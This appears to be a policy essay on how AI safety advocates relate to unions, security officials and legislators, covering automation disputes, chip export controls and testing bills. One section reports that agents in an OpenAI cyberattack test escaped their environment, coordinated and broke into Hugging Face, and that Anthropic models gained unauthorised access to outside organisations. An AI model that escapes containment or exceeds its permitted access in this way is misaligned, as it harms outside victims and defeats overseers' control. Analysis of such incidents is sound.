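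Unions have had more success blocking permission for driverless cars than passing their own mandates. Wilkins (2026), in *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars*, relays a Boston Globe report that the governor's office dropped a provision legalising services such as Waymo after meeting with labour leaders, including some from the App Drivers Union, which represents more than 70,000 gig workers. In July 2026, Teamsters Local 639 claimed in *DC TEAMSTERS, LABOR COALITION DEMAND CITY COUNCIL REJECT ANTI-WORKER WAYMO BILL* (2026) that, by its own count, legalisation had failed in every state where legislators had proposed it that year, and it named seven.

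Colorado's governor vetoed a bill in 2025 that would have required human operators in self-driving trucks, so the Teamsters asked legislators in 2026 to put the question to voters. Teamsters Local 455's *COLORADO TEAMSTERS DEMAND STATEWIDE REFERENDUM ON DRIVERLESS TRUCKS* (2026) describes the vetoed bill as bipartisan.

The idea also has support on the populist right in Washington. In 2025 Senator Hawley proposed a federal requirement for a human safety operator in autonomous vehicles. Sean O'Brien, the Teamsters' president, used to support Sanders but has grown closer to Trump. Axios reports that he also wants a federal rule for robotaxis. An advocate who endorsed such a rule would therefore not necessarily look left-wing. But an official who thinks the country must adopt AI faster than China would object whichever party proposed it.

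### The dispute over port automation

Dockworkers on the Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days in October 2024. They settled on pay first and on automation the following January. On 25 February 2025 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (2025), or ILA, announced that nearly 99 percent of voting members had approved the contract, which lasts until 30 September 2030. According to Fortune (2025), the contract gives ports more freedom to introduce new technology but requires them to hire workers when they do, and full automation is "off the table".

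The ILA's contract seems to protect workers less fully than the union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed. The Maritime Executive reports that he said it gave "full protections against automation". The previous contract, which S&P Global (2023) describes, already prohibited fully automated terminals and allowed partial automation only if employers protected workers, for instance by retraining them. The new settlement, published by the employers' alliance, USMX (2025), keeps the old terms except where it changes them. The union therefore kept the ban on fully automated terminals but made some concessions on lesser forms of automation.

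The ban comes from a private contract rather than a law, and the West Coast's contract is very different. The Pacific Maritime Association's *Technology Automation Fact Sheet 5* (2025) quotes a contract under which the western dockworkers' union may not interfere with employers' right to use "labor-saving devices". Daggett has used the West Coast as a warning. In 2023 he showed members a video claiming that automation had eliminated about 600 dockworkers' jobs in Los Angeles and Long Beach, and he attacked the Danish company Maersk for building automated terminals in America.

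Port operators and shipping companies say that American ports are falling behind more automated ones in Rotterdam, Dubai and Singapore. If they are right, importers and exporters pay for the delay, and eventually so do their customers. But Rotterdam and Singapore differ from American ports in many ways besides automation, so it would be more informative to compare the two American coasts, only one of which has the ban. Rob Atkinson, who heads the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology-industry group, made a more general argument for automation. He told the Washington Post that progress often comes from technology that replaces workers, and that unions should press for better help for people who lose their jobs.

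The military argument for automating ports also depends on the claim that automation makes them faster. The armed forces send supplies overseas through commercial ports, so slow ports could delay them in a war. This gives defence planners a reason to want faster cranes, but not an overwhelming one, because much of an army's heaviest equipment drives onto ships under its own power, and the ILA said it would keep handling military cargo during the 2024 strike.

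The union also makes a security argument, warning that cranes made in China might let a foreign government spy on a port or disable it. The US Coast Guard has raised similar concerns. It said in February 2024 that Chinese-made cranes accounted for nearly 80 percent of those at American ports, and that people could control and program them remotely. This is a reason to check or replace Chinese cranes, whether or not they are automated, but it would not justify banning automated cranes built in the United States.

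Donald Trump, then president-elect, took the union's side. After meeting Daggett in December 2024, he wrote on Truth Social that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to American workers, and that foreign companies profiting from the American market should hire Americans. The two sides reached their deal less than a month later. His statement shows that a politician can be hawkish on China and also oppose automating a particular job. It is weaker evidence of his position on AI in general, since he later pushed for fast adoption elsewhere, and a logistics officer's practical objection still applies.

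The ports are a clear case of policy conflict. Suppose a safety group endorsed the ban on full automation and the ILA endorsed mandatory tests of frontier models. A defence official might welcome the tests but still oppose the package, because it would protect a ban that applies until 2030 even if a new terminal is safe, fast and American. Better wording or a more conservative spokesman wouldn't resolve that objection.

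An exemption for defence would also be hard to write, because the same cranes can handle military and commercial containers. The safety group's effort would not have directly helped reduce catastrophic risk, since automated cranes are not frontier models. Mills Rodrigo also found that the ILA had said very little about AI.

### Dismissal by software in California

In California, State Senator Jerry McNerney's SB 7, which the labour federation and the Teamsters sponsored in 2025, sought to limit how employers use software to manage workers. It covered "automated decision systems" that produce a score, classification or recommendation. According to the California Legislature's *SB 7* (2025), the final version would have barred employers from relying solely on such a system to discipline or dismiss someone, or to cut off a gig worker's access to an app. It would also have required employers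 to tell workers about any system that affected decisions on their work, and barred them from using customer ratings as the main input to such a system.

*SB 947* (2026), an analysis of the follow-up bill by the California Senate Committee on Labor, Public Employment and Retirement, gives an example of what the sponsors feared. A man named Diallo found that his entry pass had stopped working. His company had laid off his manager, who had not renewed Diallo's contract in a new computer system. The system therefore shut down his accounts, and the company had him escorted from the building. His new manager could do nothing. The company took three weeks to find the error, and Diallo lost three weeks' pay.

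Employers, including public bodies, would have paid for the extra notices and reviews. Business groups cited an estimated cost of more than $1 billion a year, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 7*. The estimate assumed that some workers would appeal decisions or request their data. The September summary no longer lists an appeals process, so the figure probably overstates the cost of the bill that reached the governor.

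Newsom vetoed SB 7 on 13 October 2025. He shared McNerney's concern but said the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using even harmless tools. He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good work. Elletson (2025), in *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*, adds that Newsom first wanted to see how well the state's new privacy regulations dealt with the problem.

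McNerney returned with SB 947, a narrower bill, and Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. The law takes effect in July 2027. According to National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*, an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If the employer relies "primarily" on one, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. The employer can't use a result that the person fails to confirm, and must tell the employee in writing that it relied on the system this way.

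The law does not define "primarily", so courts will probably have to. It omits the advance notices and the rule on customer ratings, and ITPro's *California bans firing by 'robo boss'* (2026) reports that gig workers lost their protection too. Each violation carries a $500 penalty. A union contract can waive the law if it provides its own protection from management by algorithm, which gives unions something to bargain with.

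McNerney said of the law that AI "must remain a tool controlled by humans, not the other way around". He was talking about personnel decisions, though a safety advocate worried about loss of control could say the same thing. The law would cover an employer's use of a frontier model to score its staff, but it would not cover the risk that the same model could help with a cyberattack. California deals with that kind of danger separately in SB 53, which places its duties on developers.

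SB 947 also shows that lawmakers can sometimes remove a conflict with national security. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026) explains that an early draft exempted anything an employer did to meet federal contracts or regulations. McNerney wanted to protect systems with national-security implications, but the committee thought the wording exempted far too much else, and he agreed to narrow it. The digest of the signed law, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), allows automated systems in work on aircraft, space, defence and national-security products where an employer reasonably needs them to comply with federal law or a federal contract. Lawmakers could separate these uses because a defence contractor's personnel software is separate from a supermarket's, but port cranes are harder to divide this way.

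### Did safety organisations endorse any of this?

The committees' lists of registered supporters for SB 7 and SB 947 include no safety organisation. The supporters were mostly unions, joined by privacy, civil-liberties and workers' rights groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation and TechEquity Action. None of the three sponsors of SB 1047 (the Center for AI Safety, Encode and Economic Security Project Action) is listed. The reported allies of the Massachusetts vehicle bill were other unions and the police association, with no safety groups among them. The dockworkers' contract had no comparable list of outside supporters.

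Groups missing from these lists didn't necessarily oppose the bills, and some may have helped informally. Groups have limited staff and tend to register on bills close to their mission. Still, SEIU, UFCW and the state labour federation all supported SB 1047 in 2024 and SB 7 a year later, while none of SB 1047's sponsors were listed as supporters of SB 7. Some politicians did support both kinds of bill, including Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and voted for SB 7 in the Senate.

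The safety groups stayed out, so they did not have to defend rules on dismissal or automation to security officials, but they also gave unions little reason to expect support in return. There is no sign that any union held this against them, but a union might reasonably remember it when deciding whether to put effort into the next frontier-model bill.

### Reporting job losses instead of preventing them

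The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Hawley and Senator Warner introduced in November 2025, would require much less of employers than Hawley's proposal on driverless vehicles. Employers could still automate as they chose, but large companies and federal agencies would have to report to the Labor Department how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had decided not to fill. The department would publish the results.

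California has enacted a similar measure on a smaller scale, SB 951, which Newsom signed in the same session as SB 947. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, from January 2027 employers that already have to give notice of a mass layoff must say so if AI or other automation was a substantial cause. They must list the jobs affected, the functions they are automating and the type of technology, and the state will publish summaries. A stricter initial version from McNerney's Senate colleagues would have required 90 days' notice before any technological displacement.

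Disclosure should divide security officials less than restriction does, because it doesn't delay the adoption they consider urgent. The Pentagon could introduce maintenance software and count the jobs affected afterwards. Layoff figures might even interest officials who fear that mass unemployment would turn the public against AI. Secret programmes could cause difficulties, since the federal bill covers government agencies, but exempting classified work would have little effect on the rest of the survey. These are inferences from what the bills require, and security officials could still come to see reporting as a first step towards limits.

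Disclosure would also be easier for safety advocates to support, because ARI already wants better and faster labour-market data and most of the movement accepts disclosure rules for AI developers. But the numbers may be unreliable. When a company cuts staff after buying new software and losing a big customer, someone has to decide which caused the cuts. Executives who want to impress investors may attribute too many of them to AI, while those who fear a backlash may blame something else.

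Unions would get far less from such a bill than from a contract like the dockworkers'. A published count of lost jobs can strengthen their case for later protection, but it doesn't save those jobs. Disclosure can also be controversial. Newsom objected mainly to SB 7's notice requirements and later signed SB 947, which restricts what employers may do, so in California, at least, a narrow restriction was easier to pass than a broad duty to inform.

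## Presenting AI safety as national security

Safety advocates can also leave jobs out of their case and take it to people who worry about weapons, espionage and China. A defence official might accept tests of frontier models on their own but reject them if they were packaged with the dockworkers' ban on full automation. The federal government gave advocates some reason to try this in 2025, when it stopped using the word "safety" but kept much of the testing.

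### From AI safety to AI security

The Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute in late 2023 within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Its staff tested frontier models for dangerous capabilities under voluntary agreements with developers. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He complained that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

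Lutnick's department told CAISI to keep making voluntary agreements and to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. It also gave CAISI the new tasks of checking foreign models for back doors and covert influence, and resisting foreign regulation that burdened American companies. In September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation in which it found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

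The government therefore kept testing AI models for weapons risks, even though it disliked the word "safety". Loss of control had a weaker place in the new programme, since few people could point to a demonstrable case in 2025. The renaming doesn't prove that new wording persuades officials, because the administration chose the wording itself.

Leicht doubted that relabelling themselves would help advocates much. Leicht imagined Saul, a head of AI safety who has been around Congress for years, and Paul, a head of AI security who arrives to argue for limits on open-source models and to warn about loss of control. Officials would soon notice that Paul looked a lot like Saul and ask what the difference was, and Paul would need a better answer than that security appeals to Republicans.

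One of Leicht's readers offered an answer by distinguishing safety, a moral argument about the harm we might do to others, from security, a strategic argument about the harm that might come to us. On this view, a system that could escape human control would threaten the state itself, and governments respond to threats even when moral appeals don't persuade them. This works if Paul changes his argument as well as his job title, and says what a particular system, or an enemy using it, could do to the United States. He would still struggle to persuade an official who thinks loss of control is science fiction.

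Another reader saw a precedent in the 1950s American debate over banning nuclear tests. Scientists who had moral objections to the bomb found that they had to accept nuclear deterrence if they wanted any influence. Equally qualified scientists then questioned whether a ban was feasible, which weakened both the case for a ban and the public's belief that scientists were objective. Safety advocates who accept the race with China as their starting point could end up in a similar position, with experts who hold higher security clearances using the advocates' own premises against them.

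### David Sacks and the "doomers"

David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked safety advocates repeatedly in 2025. In August he wrote on X that "doomer" narratives had been wrong because no single model had pulled far ahead of its competitors. In October he accused Anthropic of spreading fear to obtain regulations that suited it.

Safety advocates were an odd choice of enemy for Sacks, since they were perhaps the most pro-technology of his opponents. People who wanted to protect jobs from automation had much more to disagree with him about. Leicht argued that autumn that advocates were a safer target because the Republican Party had no "AI safety senators" who would retaliate. If Sacks had been as dismissive about jobs or children's mental health, powerful Republican lawmakers would have started to question why he was so close to the president.

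Leicht also gave two other explanations, an old quarrel within Silicon Valley and the safety movement's own mistakes, including hasty political alliances. Advocates' best strategy depends on which explanation is right. If the alliances provoked Sacks, advocates could protect themselves by keeping away from unions and the left. If he attacked advocates because doing so had no downside for him, keeping away would help very little, and finding Republican allies would help more. Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws fits the latter possibility, because it directed Sacks and a colleague to leave child-safety laws out of their plan for overriding the states. But this evidence is inconclusive, since child-safety laws are popular with nearly everyone.

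Security officials weren't much help to advocates at this point. Leicht described the national-security community as "atrophied" and far out of favour with the administration, which was why Sacks and his allies could risk fighting it over selling chips to China.

### Chip exports to China

Training a frontier model takes a very large number of advanced chips, and Nvidia sells most of them. Export controls limit which chips American companies may sell to China. China hawks expect the controls to weaken Chinese AI, including military AI, while safety advocates expect them to leave fewer frontier developers who could misuse a model or lose control of it, and to give the remaining developers more time. Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, combined the two arguments in October 2026 when he introduced a bill on the theft of AI models. He said that every month without theft by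 China was "a month we gain to build the safeguards this technology needs", according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*.

A hawk may want American companies to use that month to get further ahead, while a safety advocate wants them to spend at least part of it on testing. Export controls don't require American developers to test anything, and they might complicate diplomacy. Fortune (2026) reports that some experts favour an agreement with China modelled on nuclear arms control, in which each side accepts limits and verifies the other's compliance. Chips that report their location could help with verification, but the Chinese government may be less willing to sign if China is under an export ban.

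A more specific difference is over control of model weights. ARI wants to restrict exports of the most advanced weights, as Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a Commerce Department rule of November 2026 tightened controls on chips but removed the control on weights. Removing it made little practical difference, because the Trump administration had already said it wouldn't enforce the older rule. Still, the department strengthened the controls that deny China computing power and dropped one that keeps finished models from spreading.

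For most of this period the hawks lost. In late 2025 Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, tried to add his GAIN AI Act to the annual defence bill. It would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips before companies could sell them to China. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* recounts that Nvidia led a successful lobbying campaign against the act with the White House's support. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips, one generation behind its Blackwell chips, to approved Chinese customers. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, the government was to take 25 percent of the revenue.

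The House Foreign Affairs Committee responded in January 2026 by approving the AI OVERWATCH Act by 42 votes to 2. The original version would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress 30 days before approving certain sales, which Congress could then block by joint resolution (Kasanmascheff, *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*). The bill has not become law, and licensing continued. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, which the Pentagon now lists as a Chinese military company. The two chipmakers had delivered none of these chips by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

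A scandal then succeeded where two years of argument had failed. On 29 October a newspaper reported that American intelligence officials believed a former executive of [data-centre company] to be a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to the chief executive of [chipmaker]. The data-centre company was a large customer of the chipmaker and already faced allegations that it had helped restricted chips reach China. The chief executive admitted an affair with her on 8 November, resigned on 12 November, and returned 11 days later after the president lobbied the company's board. He says he never believed she was a spy, and Beijing calls the claim unfounded. On 1 December he conceded under oath to a House committee that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said it had never knowingly sold to anyone it expected to divert them.

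Sponsors of three chip bills used the affair to demand that the new defence bill include their measures. One was the Chip Security Act, a chip-tracking bill that the Center for AI Safety Action Fund supports. Another, the MATCH Act, would press allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China. The third, the AI OVERWATCH Act, had by then become an outright ban on selling the best chips to China. Lau and colleagues describe the ban as permanent, but Eastland reports a few days later that it would last at least 18 months. They may have seen different drafts.

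Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had objected that tracking was untested and might be impossible. In the week of Huang's testimony, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign cloud customers to use its own chip-tracking software.

On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to approve adding the three bills to the defence package. Huang appeared before the committee the same day. As of 4 December, Congress had yet to pass the package, which it has passed every year for half a century. Trump had not endorsed the bills, but *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that the White House had contributed provisions targeting Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. These provisions are in the AI OVERWATCH Act.

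Safety advocates had chosen a cause that suited their security allies, and it was close to success. Their contribution is hard to judge, because the sponsors' statements in November were about Nvidia and China, and a new Democratic majority was about to take over in Congress. The cause also lost them little support on the left. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who often sides with unions, supported all three bills. *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) records her accusing Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk". An advocate could agree with both Warren and Banks on chips without discussing automation.

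The hawks still have to answer Huang's security argument, which is that barring Nvidia from selling in China gives its Chinese competitor Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve its chips. Leicht makes a related case for selling freely to countries other than China, so that they come to rely on American rather than Chinese AI. Even if both are right, controls could still slow Chinese developers in the meantime, which matters most to a safety advocate who expects dangerous models within a few years.

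### The conservative letter of May 2026

Chip controls deal with Chinese developers, so to restrain American ones, advocates needed the White House to accept testing before release. Two events had helped their case by May 2026: Anthropic had withheld its new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws, and there were reports that the administration might screen frontier models. In its *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026), sent to Trump on 11 May, ARI praised the idea of screening, cited Mythos as evidence of "broad national security risks", and asked for a more structured system than voluntary tests led by developers.

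Four days later Humans First, a conservative group that campaigns for stronger limits on AI, sent Trump a letter with more than 60 signatures. Its chair, the Tea Party activist Amy Kremer, and Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon both signed. WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems* counts around three dozen church leaders among the other signatories. The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models* also names Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, and Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, one of the best-known safety organisations.

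The signatories wanted an executive order requiring "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" of potentially dangerous frontier models before release. They listed threats to cybersecurity, infrastructure, the financial system, elections, biosecurity and the armed forces, and compared their proposal to the controls on nuclear material and the certification of aircraft. They also argued that companies couldn't police themselves, and that some had talked openly about selling their best systems to countries with different values. They objected to "unelected elites" experimenting on the public, in a passage quoted in The Daily Beast's *MAGA Revolt as 60 Rebels Gang Up to Confront Trump*.

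The signatories did mention threats to workers and children as well as to security, and Bannon has warned for more than a year that AI could devastate employment. But they asked for nothing on employment, so an official could grant the whole request without slowing the adoption of AI at work. The letter also gave safety advocates Republican allies whom the White House couldn't easily dismiss as doomers, which Leicht had said they lacked.

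The White House gave the signatories part of what they wanted. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) reports that the prevailing view there was that America would win the race through light regulation, and that even officials who favoured testing had backed away from government approval. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to a frontier model before sharing it with other trusted partners. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treats this as a sharp change of direction, but the order is voluntary and explicitly authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance. The letter may have helped, but the administration was already considering action when Humans First wrote it.

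Allies on the right have their own policy agendas, as unions do. Gold (2026), in *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, reports that in October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" that called for visa limits and export controls. A safety group that values foreign researchers or wants Democratic votes could find an association with Humans First as awkward as a joint appearance with Sanders would be when dealing with the administration.

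### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had proposed compulsory tests well before the conservative letter, when they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. The bill would set up a testing programme in the Energy Department, which runs the nuclear-weapons laboratories and can handle classified work. The programme would cover models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in SB 1047. A developer that deployed such a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

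The department would collect evidence on how likely "adverse AI incidents" are. The bill's definition includes loss of control, use as a weapon by foreign adversaries or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model deceives the people overseeing it. It also includes significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and "healthy labor markets".

The labour clause requires far less of employers than Hawley's proposal for a human operator in every autonomous vehicle. It doesn't create a right to bargain, limit automation, or require employers to report anything merely for using AI. It may also be the hardest part of the list to carry out. Testers can ask a model for help with a pathogen and see what it produces, but no laboratory test can show how many companies will lay off their accountants. The Energy Department would have to rely on economic forecasts,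 and its findings would probably become a passage in a report to Congress.

The bill's modesty is useful to a coalition. Hawley can tell workers that the bill concerns them, and a security official has no automation rule to object to. The official might dislike the ban on release without testing, and the White House later ruled out such a ban for its own framework. Congress has not passed the bill, and Leicht warned advocates in 2025 against putting much hope in it, because members of Congress gain attention from proposals they don't expect to pass and would face different incentives if they had to govern.

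### What the summer's agent incidents changed

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. Without being told to, the agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests.

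Advocates had found it difficult in 2025 to present loss of control as a demonstrable risk, but the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face gave them an example with a real victim. ARI's *AI Leaders Letter on OpenAI Hugging Face Incident* (2026), sent on 30 July, called it as clear a "warning shot" as anyone could have asked for. The signatories asked the administration to investigate with the help of independent auditors, and pointed out that the government had only a limited view of what frontier models could do.

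The administration had held back Anthropic's Mythos-class models and GPT-5.6 before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain officials' willingness to restrict a release. Fortune reports that Anthropic suspended its models to comply with export controls, which are meant to keep technology from foreigners. This suggests that officials worried more about who could get the models than about what the models might do unprompted.

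The attack had a clearer effect in Congress. Two days after OpenAI disclosed it, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) explains that developers of the most expensive and profitable systems would have to remain able to shut them down. They would also have to report serious incidents to the Homeland Security Department within 15 days, and the department could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting intelligence officials. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. SB 1047 had also required developers to be able to shut down their models, but it gave no federal security agency the power to order a shutdown.

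As introduced, the bill might not have covered the attack that prompted it. It applies to systems that a company offers to others and to incidents outside structured testing, but the attack involved an unreleased OpenAI model and began during a test.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act in November. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, developers could release the model.

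This is close to what the conservative signatories wanted, but it shows how a security agency's interests can narrow what counts as AI safety. The reviews would check for capabilities that enable serious cyberattacks or help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A deceptive model with little knowledge of weapons might pass. Gottheimer said that outside testers lacked the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, but ARI wants independent assessors to eventually take over much of the work, and Encode supported an Illinois law that relies on them.

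Secrecy also became a practical problem. The White House drew up its voluntary framework for testing models but did not publish it. In September, more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked it to do so (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They argued in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that sharing the framework only with the largest companies would damage public trust, disadvantage smaller developers and invite those large companies to shape the rules. The framework was still secret in October (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). Safety advocates have spent years asking developers to publish their tests, and they can hardly check a framework they haven't seen, though an agency used to classified work may think this secrecy normal.

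The incidents also let advocates speak more openly about the risks they care about most. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, ARI (2026), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and others appealed to national security and also described "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks to humanity". They asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, and made no demands about jobs. Progressive groups such as Public Citizen signed, as did the conservative Institute for Family Studies.

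After the attack, members of both parties proposed giving security agencies compulsory powers that the White House had rejected in June. By early December, none of the bills had become law. Most of this evidence comes from legislators and advocates, and it doesn't show that Pentagon or intelligence officials had asked for those powers.

### The House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus

On 19 November, Whitesides, Moran and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, launched the House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, an informal group of members that cannot pass bills on its own. Representative George Whitesides' *Reps. Whitesides, Moran, and Beyer Launch First Congressional Caucus Focused on AI* (2026) cites the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents as the reason for the caucus and lists its concerns as catastrophic misuse, loss of control and threats to national security. The members plan to draft and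 endorse bills and to brief colleagues when something goes wrong. Lau and colleagues add that the members intend to use contacts in the intelligence community to work out the causes.

The three chairs started with 26 other members, seven of them Republicans. *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns* (Smalley, 2026) calls that number notable given the White House's opposition to regulating AI. Republicans are still a minority of the caucus, and it began two weeks after an election that gave Democrats the House, so its Republicans will soon matter more for winning Senate votes and Trump's signature than for controlling the House agenda.

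Two of the caucus's founding members, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, had opposed SB 1047 in 2024. They may not have changed their minds, since both had wanted Congress to deal with the subject and the caucus gives them a way to help it do so. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, also joined. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat and former labour organiser, joined too, although the caucus's published plans don't cover jobs.

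## The Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill to pause data-centre construction

The security bills of 2025 and 2026 mostly left out employment. But in March 2026, Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, announced a bill that addressed job losses, electricity costs and human extinction together. It would halt construction of data centres, the buildings full of computers where developers train and run AI models, until Congress passed laws on all three.

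### What the bill would stop, and until when

The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would bar companies from starting new AI data centres, finishing those under construction or upgrading existing ones. It covers any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, and any site above 20 megawatts with the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI chips need. For comparison, the data centre that Oracle and OpenAI are building in Saline Township, Michigan, is planned at 1,400 megawatts. The bill makes no exception for military or intelligence sites. Existing data centres could keep running, and the bill does not limit what developers train in them.

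The pause would end only when Congress had met a list of conditions and expressly lifted it. The federal government would have to review AI products before release and approve them only if they did not threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". Congress would also have to adopt policies to prevent AI from displacing workers and make sure that the public shared in AI companies' wealth. Data centres built afterwards could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies. They would have to create union jobs at prevailing wages, and nearby communities could reject them.

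Some of these conditions are much harder to meet than others. Congress could set up an agency to test models within a year or two, but nobody has a proven policy for preventing job displacement, and the bill doesn't define how much displacement would be too much. A safety advocate who cared only about testing would still have to wait for the other conditions to be met. But a later Congress could repeal the act, so the conditions are better read as Sanders's opening demands than as permanent restrictions.

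The bill's findings are mostly quotations from technology executives and scientists. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the loss of entry-level office jobs, and Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate in physics, who puts the chance that AI will "wipe us out" at 10 to 20 percent. They also cite two appeals organised by the Future of Life Institute. The first, a 2023 letter, asked developers to pause for six months, and the second called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities.

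Supporters of the bill can easily leave extinction out of their case for it. In March, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) listed "the future of humanity" among the things that unsafe products threaten. The Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), from June, has nearly the same sentence but replaces "the future of humanity" with "long-term economic and social stability". Ocasio-Cortez still spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society".

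### How Sanders came to talk about extinction

Sanders first focused on jobs. According to Common Dreams' *Who Will Be in Charge?*, a report he released in October 2025 estimated that AI could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, including 40 percent of registered nursing jobs. When he interviewed Hinton at Georgetown University that November, the two talked a good deal about the working class, according to The Hoya's *Bernie Sanders, Nobel Laureate Warn Against AI Misuse, Potential Threats to Democracy*. Mint's *Why Bernie Sanders is targeting ‘richest people in the world’* recounts that he also made the economic case when he raised the idea of a moratorium on CNN in December.

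By the spring Sanders was consulting people who work on catastrophic risk. Broadband Breakfast's *Sanders Convenes Chinese and American Computer Scientists* describes a panel he held on 29 April with Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, the AI researcher David Krueger, and two Chinese experts, Zeng Yi and Xue Lan. Sanders told them that the industry was building "a runaway train with no brakes", and all four agreed that warnings such as Hinton's were not exaggerated. One of the panellists later wrote in *On today's panel with Bernie Sanders* that hearing a senator speak so plainly about extinction had confirmed his belief that some politicians act on principle.

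In September Sanders told CBS that the potential danger of AI was "probably greater than nuclear weapons" (Gulf News' *Sanders says AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons*). The next day he was due to host a private briefing for senators of both parties with Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for forecasting AI progress (The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). On 2 December he called AI a national emergency on the Senate floor. In his statement he discussed jobs, privacy, children and democracy, then named the future of the human race as a concern "that is even greater" (NDTV Profit's *AI Is A National Emergency*).

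After SB 1047, Ball worried that left-wing allies would support safety bills while dismissing the risks behind them. Some of those involved fit that description, but Sanders does not. His allies on this bill may not share his priorities.

### The unions divide

Unions backing the bill include National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants, according to Truthout (2026). At the bill's launch, Jamie Brown, a leader of the nurses' union, called the growth of data centres "a public health crisis, an environmental crisis, and a workers' rights crisis". She told the AFL-CIO's convention in June that billionaires had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", Axios reports.

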